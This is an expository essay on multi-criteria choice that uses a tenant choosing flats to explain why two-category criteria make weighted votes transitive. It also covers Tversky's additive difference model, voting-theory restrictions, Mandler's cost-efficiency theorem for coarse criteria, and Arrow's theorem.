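The table of flats illustrates these steps. Flats x and y are in the better category for rent, y and z for light, and x and z for the commute. The tenant takes y over x because light prevails over the commute, and x over z because rent prevails over light. By union, light and rent together prevail over the commute and light. Subtracting light from both sides shows that rent prevails over the commute, so the tenant takes y over z.

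The proof relies on the limit of two categories at one point, where it uses union. A criterion that favours both x over y and y over z needs three categories, so with only two the winning sets cannot overlap. The losing sets cannot overlap for the same reason, so the double losses that ruled out weights for the five-criteria tenant never arise here.

Two-category criteria do not produce a ranking under every rule, so the axioms matter as well. Suppose the tenant lets the commute prevail over light, rent over the commute, and light over rent. With the same three cutoffs, x beats y on the commute, y beats z on rent, and z beats x on light, so the cycle in the importance of the criteria produces a cycle among the flats. Decisiveness holds, because the tenant's choice on each pair depends only on which criteria favour each flat. But union and subtraction applied to the first two comparisons would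 make rent prevail over light, whereas the tenant lets light prevail over rent.

The theorem also helps explain an earlier result about choosing by checklist. In 2012 Mandler, Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied people who go through a list of desirable properties in order, at each step discarding the options that lack the property, unless all the remaining options lack it. These choices are rational. Choosing among the four flats, a tenant who checks rent, then light, then the commute discards z, then x and w, and takes y. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the same answer, with totals of 6 for y, 5 for x and w, and 3 for z. Mandler now considers the emphasis on the order of the list a little misleading, since what makes the choices rational is that each property has only two categories.

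### What a third category does

The result can fail if even one criterion has three categories. Suppose rent has a weight of 4 and places x, y and z in separate categories. The other two criteria have two categories and a weight of 3 each. One requires at least two hours of sun, which y and z have. The other requires a journey of at most 20 minutes, which only z has.

| Pair | For the first flat | For the second flat | Result |
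| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x and y | rent, 4 | light, 3 | x wins |
| y and z | rent, 4 | journey, 3 | y wins |
| z and x | light and journey, 6 | rent, 4 | z wins |

Rent gives x an advantage of 4 over y and y an advantage of 4 over z, but it gives x an advantage of only 4 over z, although x is two categories ahead. Light and the journey each differ at only one of the two steps from x to z, so their weights add up in full.

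The tenant can remove the cycle by splitting rent into two criteria, a rent of at most 800 and a rent of at most 900, each with a weight of 4. Flat x meets both, y meets one and z meets neither. The totals are then 8 for x, 4 + 3 = 7 for y and 3 + 3 = 6 for z. A rent advantage of two categories now counts twice as much as an advantage of one.

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gives a general account of this problem, which he calls the additive difference model. Each option has a value on each of n attributes. Let uᵢ(x) now stand for the subjective value of option x on attribute i. To compare x and y, the chooser takes the difference uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) on each attribute and converts it into an advantage or disadvantage with a function φᵢ. The chooser considers x at least as good as y when

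φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) ≥ 0.

Each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, and φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d), so an advantage for x is an equal disadvantage for y. Tversky proves that transitivity depends on the number of attributes:

- With three or more attributes, the preferences are transitive if and only if every φᵢ is linear, meaning that φᵢ(d) = tᵢd for some positive number tᵢ.
- With two attributes, they are transitive if and only if φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive t, so that the two functions are the same apart from a change of units.
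- With one attribute, they are always transitive.

If every φᵢ is linear, the sum is the difference between a total for x and a total for y, so transitivity follows just as it did for two-category criteria. Surprisingly, with three attributes, no other φᵢ ensure transitivity.

To see why, take two differences a and b on attribute 1. Choose a difference p on attribute 2 that exactly offsets a, so that φ₁(a) + φ₂(p) = 0, and a difference q on attribute 3 that exactly offsets b, so that φ₁(b) + φ₃(q) = 0. Let x differ from y by a on attribute 1 and p on attribute 2, and let y differ from z by b on attribute 1 and q on attribute 3. Then x ties with y, and y ties with z, so if the preferences are transitive, x ties with z. But x differs from z by a + b, p and q, so

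φ₁(a + b) + φ₂(p) + φ₃(q) = 0,

and therefore φ₁(a + b) = φ₁(a) + φ₁(b). The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through zero. The argument covers differences small enough for the other attributes to offset.

With two attributes, a and b both have to be offset on attribute 2, and the argument no longer separates them. If both attributes use the same function φ, then whatever the shape of φ, x is at least as good as y when its advantage on one attribute is at least as large as its disadvantage on the other.

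Suppose a tenant scores three flats on rent, light and the commute, each out of five. The tenant squares each difference in score, keeping its sign, so that large differences count disproportionately.

| Flat | Rent | Light | Commute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Comparing x with y gives 9 − 4 − 4 = 1, so x wins. Comparing y with z gives −4 + 9 − 4 = 1, so y wins. Comparing z with x gives −1 − 1 + 16 = 14, so z wins. This tenant uses every score and counts even the smallest differences. Tversky stresses that a chooser can end up with a cycle without overlooking anything.

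A weighted vote has φᵢ(d) = wᵢ for any positive difference and −wᵢ for any negative one. These functions jump at zero and are flat everywhere else, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but they are a limiting case of functions that it does cover. With levels 0, 1 and 2, a vote gives the same wᵢ to a difference of 2 as to a difference of 1, while a linear function would give twice as much. With levels 0 and 1, the only possible differences are −1, 0 and 1, so φᵢ(d) = wᵢd.

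The two-category result holds for every function in the model, not just voting. Since φᵢ(0) = 0 and φᵢ(−1) = −φᵢ(1), every such function is linear when an attribute has only two levels. A tenant who squares differences, takes their square roots, or uses only their sign will therefore have transitive preferences if every attribute has two levels.

Linear functions also let the tenant use either of two methods that Tversky distinguishes. In the first, people score each option separately and then compare the totals. In the second, they compare the options attribute by attribute and then add up the advantages. He thinks people are more likely to use the first method when they see the options one at a time, as when election candidates give separate speeches, and the second when they see the attributes one at a time, as when all the candidates discuss the same issue in turn. The methods agree only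 if the functions are linear. With two-category criteria they always agree, so a tenant can score each flat after viewing it and doesn't need to go back to compare it with the others.

### Restrictions from voting theory

Voting theorists were looking for ways to avoid cycles long before Mandler wrote about criteria. Most of their results concern simple majority rule, but they carry over to weighted votes because a voter with a weight of k has the same effect as k voters with the same ranking and one vote each. *Dealing with incomplete agents' preferences and an uncertain agenda* (2009) uses this substitution to extend results about Condorcet winners. The substitution requires whole-number weights, but Fishburn shows that every weighted vote on pairs can be given such weights without changing any outcome.

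Voters have dichotomous preferences if their rankings have only two levels. A criterion with only two levels is a yes-or-no test. Ken-ichi Inada showed in 1964 that majority rule is transitive for voters with dichotomous preferences, which is the equal-weight case of Mandler's first result. François Maniquet and Philippe Mongin (2015) studied approval voting for the same kind of voters.

Duncan Black's 1948 restriction, single-peaked preferences, allows as many levels as we like. It requires the options to lie along a line in such a way that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. This suits criteria that pull one quantity in different directions. Suppose a tenant can choose between floors 1 to 4 of a building with no lift:

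| Criterion | Weight | Ranking of floors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few stairs | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Light | 3 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Quiet | 2 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |

We add up the weights of the criteria in order of their favourite floor, starting from floor 1. The running total is 4 at floor 1 and 6 at floor 3, where it passes half the overall weight of 9. Floor 3 then beats every other floor. The criteria whose favourite is floor 3 or higher prefer it to any lower floor, and those whose favourite is floor 3 or lower prefer it to floor 4. Each group has more than half the weight. The full result is 3, 2, 4, 1, which is the ranking by quiet, although quiet has the smallest weight.

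The three flats x, y and z cannot be arranged along a line so that rent, light and the commute each have a single peak. If they could, the middle flat would not be the worst on any criterion, but each flat is the worst on one of them.

Sen's value restriction of 1966 generalises this observation. It requires that, among any three options, there is one that all the voters agree is not the worst, or not the best, or not in the middle. If the rankings are strict and no vote ties, the three options cannot form a cycle. To prove this, call that option x and suppose, for contradiction, that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

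- If x is never the worst, then every criterion that puts z above x must rank them z, x, y, and so also puts z above y. These criteria hold more than half of the weight, so z beats y, which contradicts the cycle.
- If x is never the best, then every criterion that puts x above y must rank them z, x, y, and so puts z above y. Again z beats y.
- If x is never in the middle, then every criterion that puts x above y also puts it above z. So x beats z as well as y, which contradicts the cycle.

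The same reasoning works for a cycle in the other direction. When the voters are criteria, an option that is never in the middle would be something unusual, like a houseboat among flats, which is either the best or the worst on each criterion. Fishburn suggests a similar case in politics, a candidate whom each voter either violently likes or violently dislikes.

Following Inada's 1969 work, Fishburn sets out which restrictions guarantee transitivity when voters can rank options as tied. The table gives the main restrictions for any three flats, ignoring criteria that rank all three equally.

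| What the criteria have in common | Transitive even if votes can tie? |
| --- | --- |
| Every criterion puts two of the flats level | Yes |
| For some order x, y, z, every criterion gives this order, its reverse, or puts x and z level | Yes |
| One flat is at least as good as another on every criterion | No |
| One flat beats at least one of the others on every criterion, or loses to at least one on every criterion | No |
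| One flat either beats both others or loses to both on every criterion | No |

If the answer is no, the vote is still transitive when all weights are whole numbers and the weights of the criteria that count add up to an odd number. Otherwise it can be intransitive, as in the example from the start of this section. Criteria with half of the weight rank the flats x, y, z, and those with the other half rank them z, x, y. Flat x is never the worst and is always better than y, but the vote is intransitive because y ties with z and z ties with x.

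Most of these restrictions describe how the criteria relate to each other. A tenant needs to know the other criteria and the flats to tell whether rent is single-peaked. The tenant can divide a criterion into two categories without considering the others, by choosing a cutoff.

No weaker restriction of this sort would work. If a rule about individual criteria treats all flats alike and allows some criterion to put three flats in three separate categories, it must also allow criteria that rank those flats in any order, including x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. With equal weights, these three criteria produce a cycle.

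### Checking a particular set of rankings

The restrictions guarantee transitivity for all weights, but a vote with particular weights can be transitive without meeting any of them. *Conditions for Social Preference Transitivity When Cycle Involved and A Ô-Î Framework* (2022) gives an example with five voters. One ranks x and y level above z, one ranks x above y and z level, and the other three have the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, which form a cycle. These preferences are neither dichotomous nor value-restricted, but the majority prefers x to y, y to z and x to z.

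*A necessary and sufficient single-profile condition for transitivity of the majority rule* (2012) shows that, for a given set of rankings, the majority relation is transitive if and only if the rankings are not "balanced". When the rankings are strict and no vote ties, we can carry out an equivalent check on each set of three flats by cancelling opposite rankings. If one criterion ranks the flats x, y, z and another ranks them z, y, x, equal weights on the two cancel on every pair, so we can subtract the smaller weight from both. The six possible rankings form three pairs of opposites, so at most three rankings remain.

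If the remaining rankings are x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, or the reverse of all three, the vote forms a cycle when each ranking has less than half of the remaining weight. If one has more than half, the vote follows that ranking. With any other combination, some flat is never first, never second or never third, so value restriction holds and the vote is transitive.

With weights of 4 for rent, 3 for light and 2 for the commute, the vote on the original three flats produces a cycle. Suppose the tenant adds storage space as a fourth criterion, with a weight of 2, and it ranks the flats x, z, y. This is the reverse of the ranking by light, so storage cancels 2 of light's 3 points. That leaves 4 for rent, 1 for light and 2 for the commute. Rent now has more than half the total weight, so the vote ranks the flats x, y, z. If storage had a weight of only 0.5, light would keep 2.5 points and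 the cycle would remain.

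## The cost case for two-category criteria

A tenant who only checks whether the rent is at most 900 treats flats at 650 and 900 as equally cheap. Such tests make the weighted vote transitive, but they ignore a lot of information. Mandler justifies them by the effort they save. If the effort of deciding takes a certain form, two-category criteria take the least effort to tell many options apart.

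### Distinctions multiply and costs add

In Mandler's example, a person who wants to rank films sorts them into four genres, three kinds of director, and casts that are famous or not. If every combination exists, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 types of film. Ranking the categories takes 6 comparisons for the genres, 3 for the directors and 1 for the casts, or 10 in total. Comparing every type of film with every other takes 24 × 23 / 2 = 276.

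The real gap is smaller, because people who assume that their own ranking is transitive can skip many comparisons. Mandler notes that they need roughly n log₂ n comparisons for n types, or about 110 here. The count of 10 also leaves out the work of finding out about the directors and deciding how much each criterion matters. The resulting ranking is less flexible too, because the weighting axioms require the director to count in the same way in every genre. People who compare films directly can discover that they like arty directors in dramas but not in comedies.

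Still, the advantage of criteria grows quickly. Adding another two-category criterion doubles the number of types and requires only one more comparison.

### Nine classes

Mandler measures what a set of criteria achieves by counting the choice classes it produces, which are groups of options the chooser treats as interchangeable. The maximum number of classes is the product of the number of categories in each criterion. A chooser who wants more classes can divide the existing criteria into more categories or add new criteria.

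Adding two-category criteria gives more classes for the same number of dividing lines than adding categories to existing criteria. If a criterion has e categories, where e is more than 2, merging two of them removes one dividing line, and adding a new two-category criterion puts one back. The number of combinations rises from e to 2(e − 1), an increase of e − 2.

For the cost of a criterion with e categories, Mandler suggests the formula

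κ(e) = p(e − 1) + q·e(e − 1)/2 + f.

Here p is the cost of drawing each dividing line, q is the cost of comparing two categories, and f is the fixed cost of finding a new criterion and deciding its weight. The table applies this formula, with p = q = 1, to a chooser who needs at least nine classes. Mandler compares two three-category criteria with four two-category ones.

| Criteria | Most classes possible | Cost if f = 0 | Cost if f = 5 | Cost if f = 50 |
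| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One with nine categories | 9 | 44 | 49 | 94 |
| Two with three categories | 9 | 10 | 20 | 110 |
| One with three, two with two | 12 | 9 | 24 | 159 |
| Four with two categories | 16 | 8 | 28 | 208 |

The four two-category criteria have the lowest total cost and allow the most classes when there is no fixed cost. If the fixed cost is large, using a single criterion costs least, which amounts to ranking the options directly.

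### The theorem

A set of criteria is efficient if no other set gives at least as many classes at no greater cost, while doing better on one of the two. Mandler proves that every efficient set contains only two-category criteria if and only if

κ(e) > κ(2) × ⌈log₂ e⌉ for every e greater than 2.

The brackets mean rounding up, so ⌈log₂ e⌉ is the smallest number of two-category criteria that can produce at least e combinations. The theorem holds for any finite number of options.

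To prove that the condition is sufficient, suppose it holds but some efficient set includes a criterion with e > 2 categories. Replace this criterion with ⌈log₂ e⌉ two-category criteria. These have at least e combinations, so the chooser can have at least as many classes as before. By the condition, they also cost less than the criterion they replace. The original set was therefore not efficient.

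For the converse, suppose the condition fails for some e, and take a collection of e options. A single criterion with e categories separates all of them and costs no more than separating them with two-category criteria. So some efficient set uses a criterion with more than two categories.

The condition is mild for large e. A criterion with 1,000 categories only has to cost a little more than ten times as much as one with two, so the condition can hold even if the cost of each extra category falls towards zero. Mandler shows that the same condition determines when binary digits are the cheapest way to store whole numbers.

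### The cost of finding another criterion

The condition is much stricter for e = 3, where it requires κ(3) > 2κ(2). Under Mandler's formula, κ(3) − 2κ(2) = q − f, so the condition holds only if the fixed cost is less than the cost of comparing two categories. That seems unlikely in practice, because thinking of a new consideration and deciding how much it matters is usually harder than deciding whether you prefer comedies to documentaries. Mandler accepts that a large fixed cost can make finer criteria efficient, but under the formula a modest one is enough.

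Part of the problem is rounding, since separating three options takes two two-category criteria, which could separate four. When the chooser needs a very large number of classes, rounding hardly matters, and the best number of categories minimises κ(e)/log₂ e. With p = q = 1, the best number is two until f reaches about 3, three when f is 10 and eight when f is 100. So when the fixed cost is high, the argument for coarse criteria still holds, but the argument for exactly two categories does not.

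The formula also overstates the cost of some fine criteria. Listings already give the rent as a number, and one judgement, that lower is better, ranks every rent. A rent criterion with a hundred categories therefore takes little more effort to use than one with two, so the condition fails. Mandler's argument works better for things that take research and judgement to sort, such as the quality of a neighbourhood.

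A tenant may have a reason to use coarse categories even when fine ones take no extra effort. Al-Najjar and Pai (2014), in *Coarse decision making and overfitting*, study people who avoid fine-grained rules because such rules would fit accidents in limited data. A tenant who has lived in four flats can't tell from experience how much difference each extra 50 in rent makes, and might do better with a rough limit.

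Using many coarse criteria also gives the chooser more to combine. In Mandler's formula, the work of choosing a weight, f, is the same for every criterion. Without weights, the work can grow much faster. Suppose a tenant wants to work out which combinations of passed tests are enough to accept a flat, knowing only that passing more tests never hurts. According to *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026), the best method takes up to 6 questions for 3 criteria and up to 70 for 7. Hansel's general formula gives 462 for 10. So the reduction in work depends on having a simple rule for combining the criteria, as well as on the criteria being coarse.

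### What a coarse criterion loses

Counting classes treats all distinctions as equally useful. Mandler also gives an example that measures how much finer categories improve a person's choices. For each attribute, the person chooses between two versions, whose values to them are random numbers spread evenly between −½ and ½. A criterion with e categories shows which of e equal intervals each value falls in.

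| Categories | Expected value of the choice | Share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.125 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.148 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.156 | 94% |
| Perfect discrimination | 0.167 | 100% |

If the two values are independent, these figures follow from the formula (1 − 1/e²)/6. With perfect discrimination, the better of the two values is 1/6 on average. A criterion does worse only when both values fall in the same interval, which happens with probability 1/e. The person then picks at random and loses 1/(6e) on average.

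The expected value depends on the cutoff. It is 0.125 when the cutoff is in the middle but only 0.045 when nine out of ten options pass the test, because the test then usually fails to separate the two options.

Mandler assumes that a person can choose each attribute separately, as someone building a house can choose its heating and its architecture. A tenant can't combine the rent of one flat with the light of another, but coarse criteria lose slightly less in that case. Suppose two flats differ on three equally important attributes, with all the values independent and spread as before. Choosing by the number of two-category tests each flat passes gives an expected value of 0.234, which is 82% of the 0.285 from perfect discrimination.

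If one criterion matters far more than the others, it may be better to refine it than to add a minor one. Mandler therefore extends the model to criteria of unequal value. The value of a set is the product of the values of its criteria, and a criterion can be worth up to a fixed multiple of its number of categories. Under some further assumptions, the number of categories in each criterion of an efficient set has an upper limit, which may be well above two.

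One assumption is that, as e grows, the cost of a criterion eventually exceeds any multiple of some positive power of e. A cost proportional to √e satisfies this, but a cost that grows like log₂ e does not, although the first theorem allows it. Another assumption is that the chooser can always find a new attribute of non-negligible value. A tenant who cares only about rent and light will run out of attributes and may then do better to refine those two criteria. Mandler similarly says that someone who cares only about the acting in a film should classify actors finely.

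### When attributes overlap

The number of classes reaches the full product only if every combination of categories occurs among the options. The three tests applied earlier to flats x, w, y and z could separate eight types of flat, but these four flats belong to only three types, because x and w pass the same tests. If the tenant drops the journey test, the totals become 7 for y, 4 for x and w, and 3 for z. The ranking stays the same, so the journey test was unnecessary for these flats.

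Several tests on the same attribute overlap in a similar way. The tenant who split rent into limits of 800 and 900 removed a cycle, but no flat can meet the first limit and fail the second. The two tests therefore give three categories, not four, and each further limit adds only one more. Mandler proves that criteria achieve the full product of their category counts exactly when we can relabel the options as all the combinations of separate attributes, with one criterion for each attribute. Real attributes are often related, as when cheap flats tend to be dark, so a tenant may need more tests than the theory suggests.

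### Choosing by checklist

A chooser can also avoid setting weights by using a checklist, which eliminates options one property at a time. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *A million answers to twenty questions*, show that the number of levels a checklist can distinguish grows exponentially with its length. Twenty properties can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, levels.

Mandler's *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (2020) shows that a checklist of ⌈log₂ n⌉ yes-or-no properties, applied in order, can reproduce a ranking with n levels. The construction numbers the levels in binary from 0 for the worst to n − 1 for the best, with leading zeros so that all the numbers have the same length. The first property is having a 1 as the first digit, the second is having a 1 as the second digit, and so on. With eight levels, level 6 is 110 and level 5 is 101. Both have the first property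 but only level 6 has the second, so the checklist chooses it. This always works, because the larger of two binary numbers has a 1 at the first digit where they differ. No checklist can be shorter, because k properties allow only 2ᵏ patterns of having and lacking them, and a checklist can't separate two levels that share a pattern.

This proves that a short checklist exists for every finite ranking, but not that it is easy to find or use. The third property in the eight-level example belongs to levels 1, 3, 5 and 7, and there may be no ordinary feature that exactly those flats share. In the 2008 version of their paper, Mandler and colleagues give the example of a rule doctors use to decide whether to give a certain antibiotic to young children with pneumonia. They don't prescribe it if the child has had a fever for less than two days or is under three years old, and otherwise they do. Written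 as a checklist, the rule has three properties, which we could reduce to one, "the child gets the treatment that the rule recommends", but a doctor would still have to check the fever and the age.

The efficiency theorem has the same weakness. It assumes that all two-category criteria cost the same, however artificial their categories are.

### Economy without rationality

Mandler (2015), in *Rational agents are the quickest*, considers choosers who go through criteria in order and let the first one that ranks a pair decide it. Whatever limits are set on how finely the criteria can discriminate, a sequence with the minimum number of criteria can produce any complete and transitive preference. For every irrational preference, there are some limits under which no such sequence can produce it. For example, a single cyclic criterion with three categories can rank x over y, y over z and z over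 x, but no sequence of two-category criteria can produce this cycle. Knoblauch (2022), in *The lexicographic complexity of asymmetric binary relations*, measures how far a relation is from having a utility function by the smallest number of three-category criteria that can generate it.

These results show that the least demanding way to choose can also be rational, but not that people choose this way. Mandler notes that people can keep only about four items in working memory, which would limit them to criteria with at most three categories, since four categories require six comparisons. He suggests that this limit may be an efficient adaptation rather than a defect. But people would use coarse categories in either case, and might also do so to avoid overfitting, so we can't tell which explanation is right just from seeing that they use them.

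Efficiency does not guarantee rationality either. The abstract of Mandler's 2020 article concludes that "decision-making efficiency implies rational choice", but this also requires the weighting axioms and the Condorcet rule. The tenant in the earlier example got a cycle from three two-category criteria by letting the commute prevail over light, rent over the commute, and light over rent. If this tenant chooses whichever flat more of the criteria favour in all other cases, no two types of flat tie, so the tenant can distinguish all eight types, the most that three such criteria allow. The tenant's decision-making costs are no higher than those of someone who uses the same criteria with weights, but the choices are still not rational.

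## Arrow's theorem and one chooser's criteria

A weighted vote on full rankings can produce a cycle unless one criterion outweighs all the others together. Two-category criteria avoid cycles, but a tenant who uses them ignores much of the information in the rankings. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can combine full rankings without cycles and also meet a few modest requirements. Arrow was writing about voters, but his proof also applies to criteria.

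### What the premises ask of a tenant

The theorem concerns methods that turn the rankings by each criterion, with ties allowed, into an overall ranking. Bouyssou and colleagues state it with five premises, which become the following when we replace voters with criteria:

- Universality: the method gives a result whatever the rankings by the criteria are.
- Transitivity: the result is always a complete and transitive relation.
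- Unanimity: if one flat ranks above another on every criterion, it ranks above it overall.
- Independence: the overall order of two flats depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no criterion is such that whenever it ranks one flat above another, the overall ranking does too.

With at least three flats and a finite number of criteria, no method satisfies all five.

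Universality is a reasonable condition for a tenant who wants to settle on a method before seeing any flats. It is too strong if some combinations of rankings can't occur, for example because every flat with more sun also costs more. Transitivity, together with the Condorcet rule, makes the tenant's choices rational.

Under independence, the tenant can't consider how much cheaper x is than y, or how either compares with z.

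Non-dictatorship is the premise that changes most when we move from voters to criteria. In an election it protects people, whereas criteria have no rights to protect. A tenant may want to rank flats by rent, using light to break ties and the journey to break any that remain. This method satisfies the other four premises. Its drawback is practical, because a flat that costs 1 a month less would win however dark it was, and most tenants would not want that.

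### How one criterion comes to decide everything

A group of criteria wins x over y if x ranks above y overall whenever every criterion in the group ranks x above y and all the others rank y above x. The first step of the proof shows that if a group wins one pair, then for any options a and b, a ranks above b overall whenever the whole group ranks a above b, however the other criteria rank them.

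Suppose a group wins x over y. Let the group rank the flats x, y, z, and let every other criterion rank y above both x and z. Then x ranks above y overall because the group wins that pair, y ranks above z by unanimity, and x ranks above z by transitivity. The other criteria may order x and z either way, so by independence x ranks above z whenever the group puts it there. If the group ranks the flats z, x, y instead, a similar argument shows that z ranks above y whenever the group puts it there. Repeating these two arguments shows that the group wins every pair.

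All the criteria together win every pair, by unanimity. So there is a smallest group that wins some pair, say x over y. Suppose it has more than one member, and consider these rankings:

- One criterion from the group: x, y, z
- The rest of the group: z, x, y
- All criteria outside the group: y, z, x

These are the three rankings that made the weighted vote form a cycle. The whole group ranks x above y, so x ranks above y overall. If z ranked above y overall, then by independence the rest of the group would be enough to rank z above y without the first criterion, and would be a smaller winning group. So y is at least as good as z overall, and by transitivity x ranks above z. But only the first criterion ranks x above z, so it decides that pair alone and is itself a smaller winning group. The smallest group must therefore have just one member, and by the first step that criterion is a dictator.

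The earlier result about weighted votes on strict rankings is a special case of this.

### Two ways to score flats

Scoring methods show which premise a tenant gives up by insisting on a definite answer. The earlier tenant gave two points for first place and one for second, with weights of 2 for rent (x, y, z), 3 for light (y, z, x) and 2 for the journey (z, x, y). This is the Borda method, and Kretz and Puppe distinguish two versions of it.

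The tenant calculates new scores for each menu in the local version and keeps the scores from the full set in the global version.

| | Local scores | Global scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice from {x, y, z} | y | y |
| Choice from {x, y} | x | y |
| Choice from {x, y} if the light ranking changes to y, x, z | x | x |

The global tenant's choices are rational, but they break independence. In the last row, y still ranks above x on light, so the order of x and y is unchanged on every criterion. The choice between them switches anyway, because x has moved up to second place on light and now scores 9 to y's 8.

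The local tenant breaks alpha but satisfies independence, at least in Arrow's original wording, which concerns one menu at a time. Under that wording, the choice from a menu must stay the same as long as each criterion's ordering of the flats in that menu stays the same. The local tenant's choice from {x, y} depends only on how the criteria order x and y.

Kretz and Puppe trace some of the confusion between the two requirements to Arrow. In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow defends independence with an example in which two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. If the four places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, x wins with 10 points to z's 8. If y withdraws and the places earn 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie on 7. Arrow took this as a breach of independence, but independence does not apply because the menu has changed. The example violates beta instead, since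 z ties with x when y is absent and loses to x when y is present.

Independence alone is therefore easy to satisfy. The impossibility comes from combining it with the demand that choices from different menus fit one relation.

### Asking for less than a full ranking

A tenant could try relaxing that demand so that only the strict part of the overall relation has to be transitive and ties need not be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that the other premises then imply an oligarchy, a group of criteria that prevails whenever its members agree and in which each member can block any strict overall preference that goes against its own.

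Bouyssou and colleagues give an example with six voters that we can apply to a tenant. Rent and light weigh 0.4 each, and four minor criteria weigh 0.05 each. The tenant prefers one flat to another only if the criteria in its favour weigh more than 0.7 together, and otherwise treats the two as tied. Rent and light together weigh 0.8, which is enough. Without both, a flat can reach at most 0.6. So the tenant prefers a flat exactly when it is better on both rent and light, and the four minor criteria never affect the preference.

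An oligarchy of one criterion is a dictatorship. If the oligarchy includes every criterion, the tenant strictly prefers one flat to another only when all the criteria agree, so flats x, y and z all tie.

An even weaker requirement is that the overall relation has no strict cycles. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that, under further conditions, at least one criterion then has a veto, meaning that if it ranks x above y, the tenant can't strictly prefer y to x. The main further condition is that a tie breaks as soon as one criterion moves in favour of an option. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2022) describes a rule that fails this condition and gives no criterion a veto. With three options and strict rankings, the rule counts one option as better than another only if more than two thirds of the criteria favour it.

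Such a rule can't produce a cycle. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, less than a third of the criteria would oppose each result. At least one criterion would then support all three results, which is impossible because each criterion ranks the options. With n options, the threshold needed to rule out cycles rises to (n − 1)/n. A tenant choosing among ten flats by seven equal criteria would need more than 90 per cent of the criteria to agree, which means all seven, so every criterion again has a veto.

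A veto is not always bad for one chooser. Some multicriteria methods, such as the ELECTRE family, deliberately include one for cases where an option is much worse on some criterion. Under independence, though, a veto can't depend on the size of the difference, so a tenant who gave rent a veto would have to use it even for a difference of 1 a month.

Douglas Blair, Georges Bordes, Jerry Kelly and Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that requiring only choices from the tenant, and not a relation, does not help much if the choices must stay consistent across menus. The choices from pairs still define a base relation. Alpha rules out strict cycles in this relation, so the veto results apply. Path independence makes its strict part transitive, so Gibbard's oligarchy result applies. The tenant may choose from larger menus in ways that no relation explains, but the same few criteria still control the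 choices from pairs.

### Combining choices instead of rankings

Kretz and Puppe replace rankings with choice functions, one for each criterion and one for the tenant. They treat a choice function as a list of yes-or-no answers about whether to keep a given flat from a given menu. Independence now requires the tenant's answer to each question to depend only on the criteria's answers to the same question. They also assume that extra support never counts against a flat, and that when all the criteria have the same choice function, the tenant has it too.

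Taking a majority vote of the criteria on whether to keep each flat can leave the tenant with none. If only x is kept on rent, only y on light and only z on the journey, each of the three flats is rejected on two of the three criteria.

Four theorems describe which rules remain. In each, the tenant's choices must meet the same consistency conditions as the choices by the criteria.

| Consistency required | Rules that remain |
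| --- | --- |
| Alpha and gamma, or any stronger condition up to strict rankings | One criterion makes every choice |
| Gamma only, with at least four options | One criterion makes every choice except from the full set, where the tenant keeps its picks and may keep others too |
| Path independence | Keep whatever at least one criterion in some fixed group keeps |
| None, with criteria treated alike and options in a menu treated alike | Keep any option that enough criteria keep |

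When the fixed group includes every criterion, the rule for path-independent choices is the one the either-or tenant uses, which breaks gamma. This explains why gamma, though it looks harmless, is the main cause of the bad results in the first two rows.

In the last row, the quota must be low enough that at least one option in every menu meets it. With seven criteria and three flats, some flat must get at least three votes, so the quota can be as high as three. When there are at least as many flats as criteria, each criterion might keep a different flat, so the quota must be one.

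The independence condition is considerably stronger than Arrow's, as Kretz and Puppe acknowledge. Suppose a tenant keeps every flat that no other flat beats on all the criteria. Rent ranks the flats x, y, z and light ranks them z, y, x. No flat beats y on both, so the tenant keeps it, although it is best on neither. Now let the light ranking change to z, x, y. Flat x beats y on both criteria, so the tenant drops y. In the full menu, y is still best on neither criterion, so its status on each is unchanged and the rule breaks their condition. But the order of x and y by light did change, which Arrow allows to matter, and the tenant's reason for dropping y seems a good one.

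A weaker condition lets the choice from a menu depend on everything the criteria choose from that menu, but not on their choices from other menus. Approval voting, which keeps the options that the most criteria keep, satisfies this condition. However, approval voting is not consistent across menus when the criteria are full rankings. Suppose three criteria rank the flats x, y, z; y, x, z; and z, y, x. All three flats tie in the full menu because each is ranked first by one criterion, but if z is removed, y beats x by two criteria to one.

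The inconsistency disappears when each criterion sorts the flats into two categories. Each criterion then keeps the flats in its better category, or every flat if the menu contains none of those. A criterion that keeps every flat adds one vote to each, which does not affect their order. The tenant therefore chooses by the number of criteria that place each flat in the better category, whatever the menu.

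### Whether the theorem threatens choice by criteria

Arrow and Hervé Raynaud took up the problem in a 1986 book on industrial decisions. A firm that ranks projects by cost, safety and speed is formally in the same position as an electorate, so it can't expect a satisfactory way of combining those rankings either. Bouyssou and colleagues report that some critics have concluded that multicriteria methods are doomed, but they consider this too radical, since the theorem shows only that a method has to compromise between requirements. They also note that a person with several criteria can often state some overall preferences directly and use them to set the weights, which a society can't do because it has no preference of its own.

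One way to avoid Arrow's result is to use two-category criteria, which do not meet the universality premise. A weighted vote on such criteria, with weights of 4, 3 and 2, satisfies all the other premises. It is transitive, a flat that passes every test beats one that fails them all, the order of two flats depends only on their own results, and light and the journey together can outweigh rent. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, notes that versions of Arrow's theorem with weaker domain assumptions typically still need three options that the criteria can rank in every possible way. Two-category criteria cannot meet this requirement, because at least two of any three options must fall in the same category.

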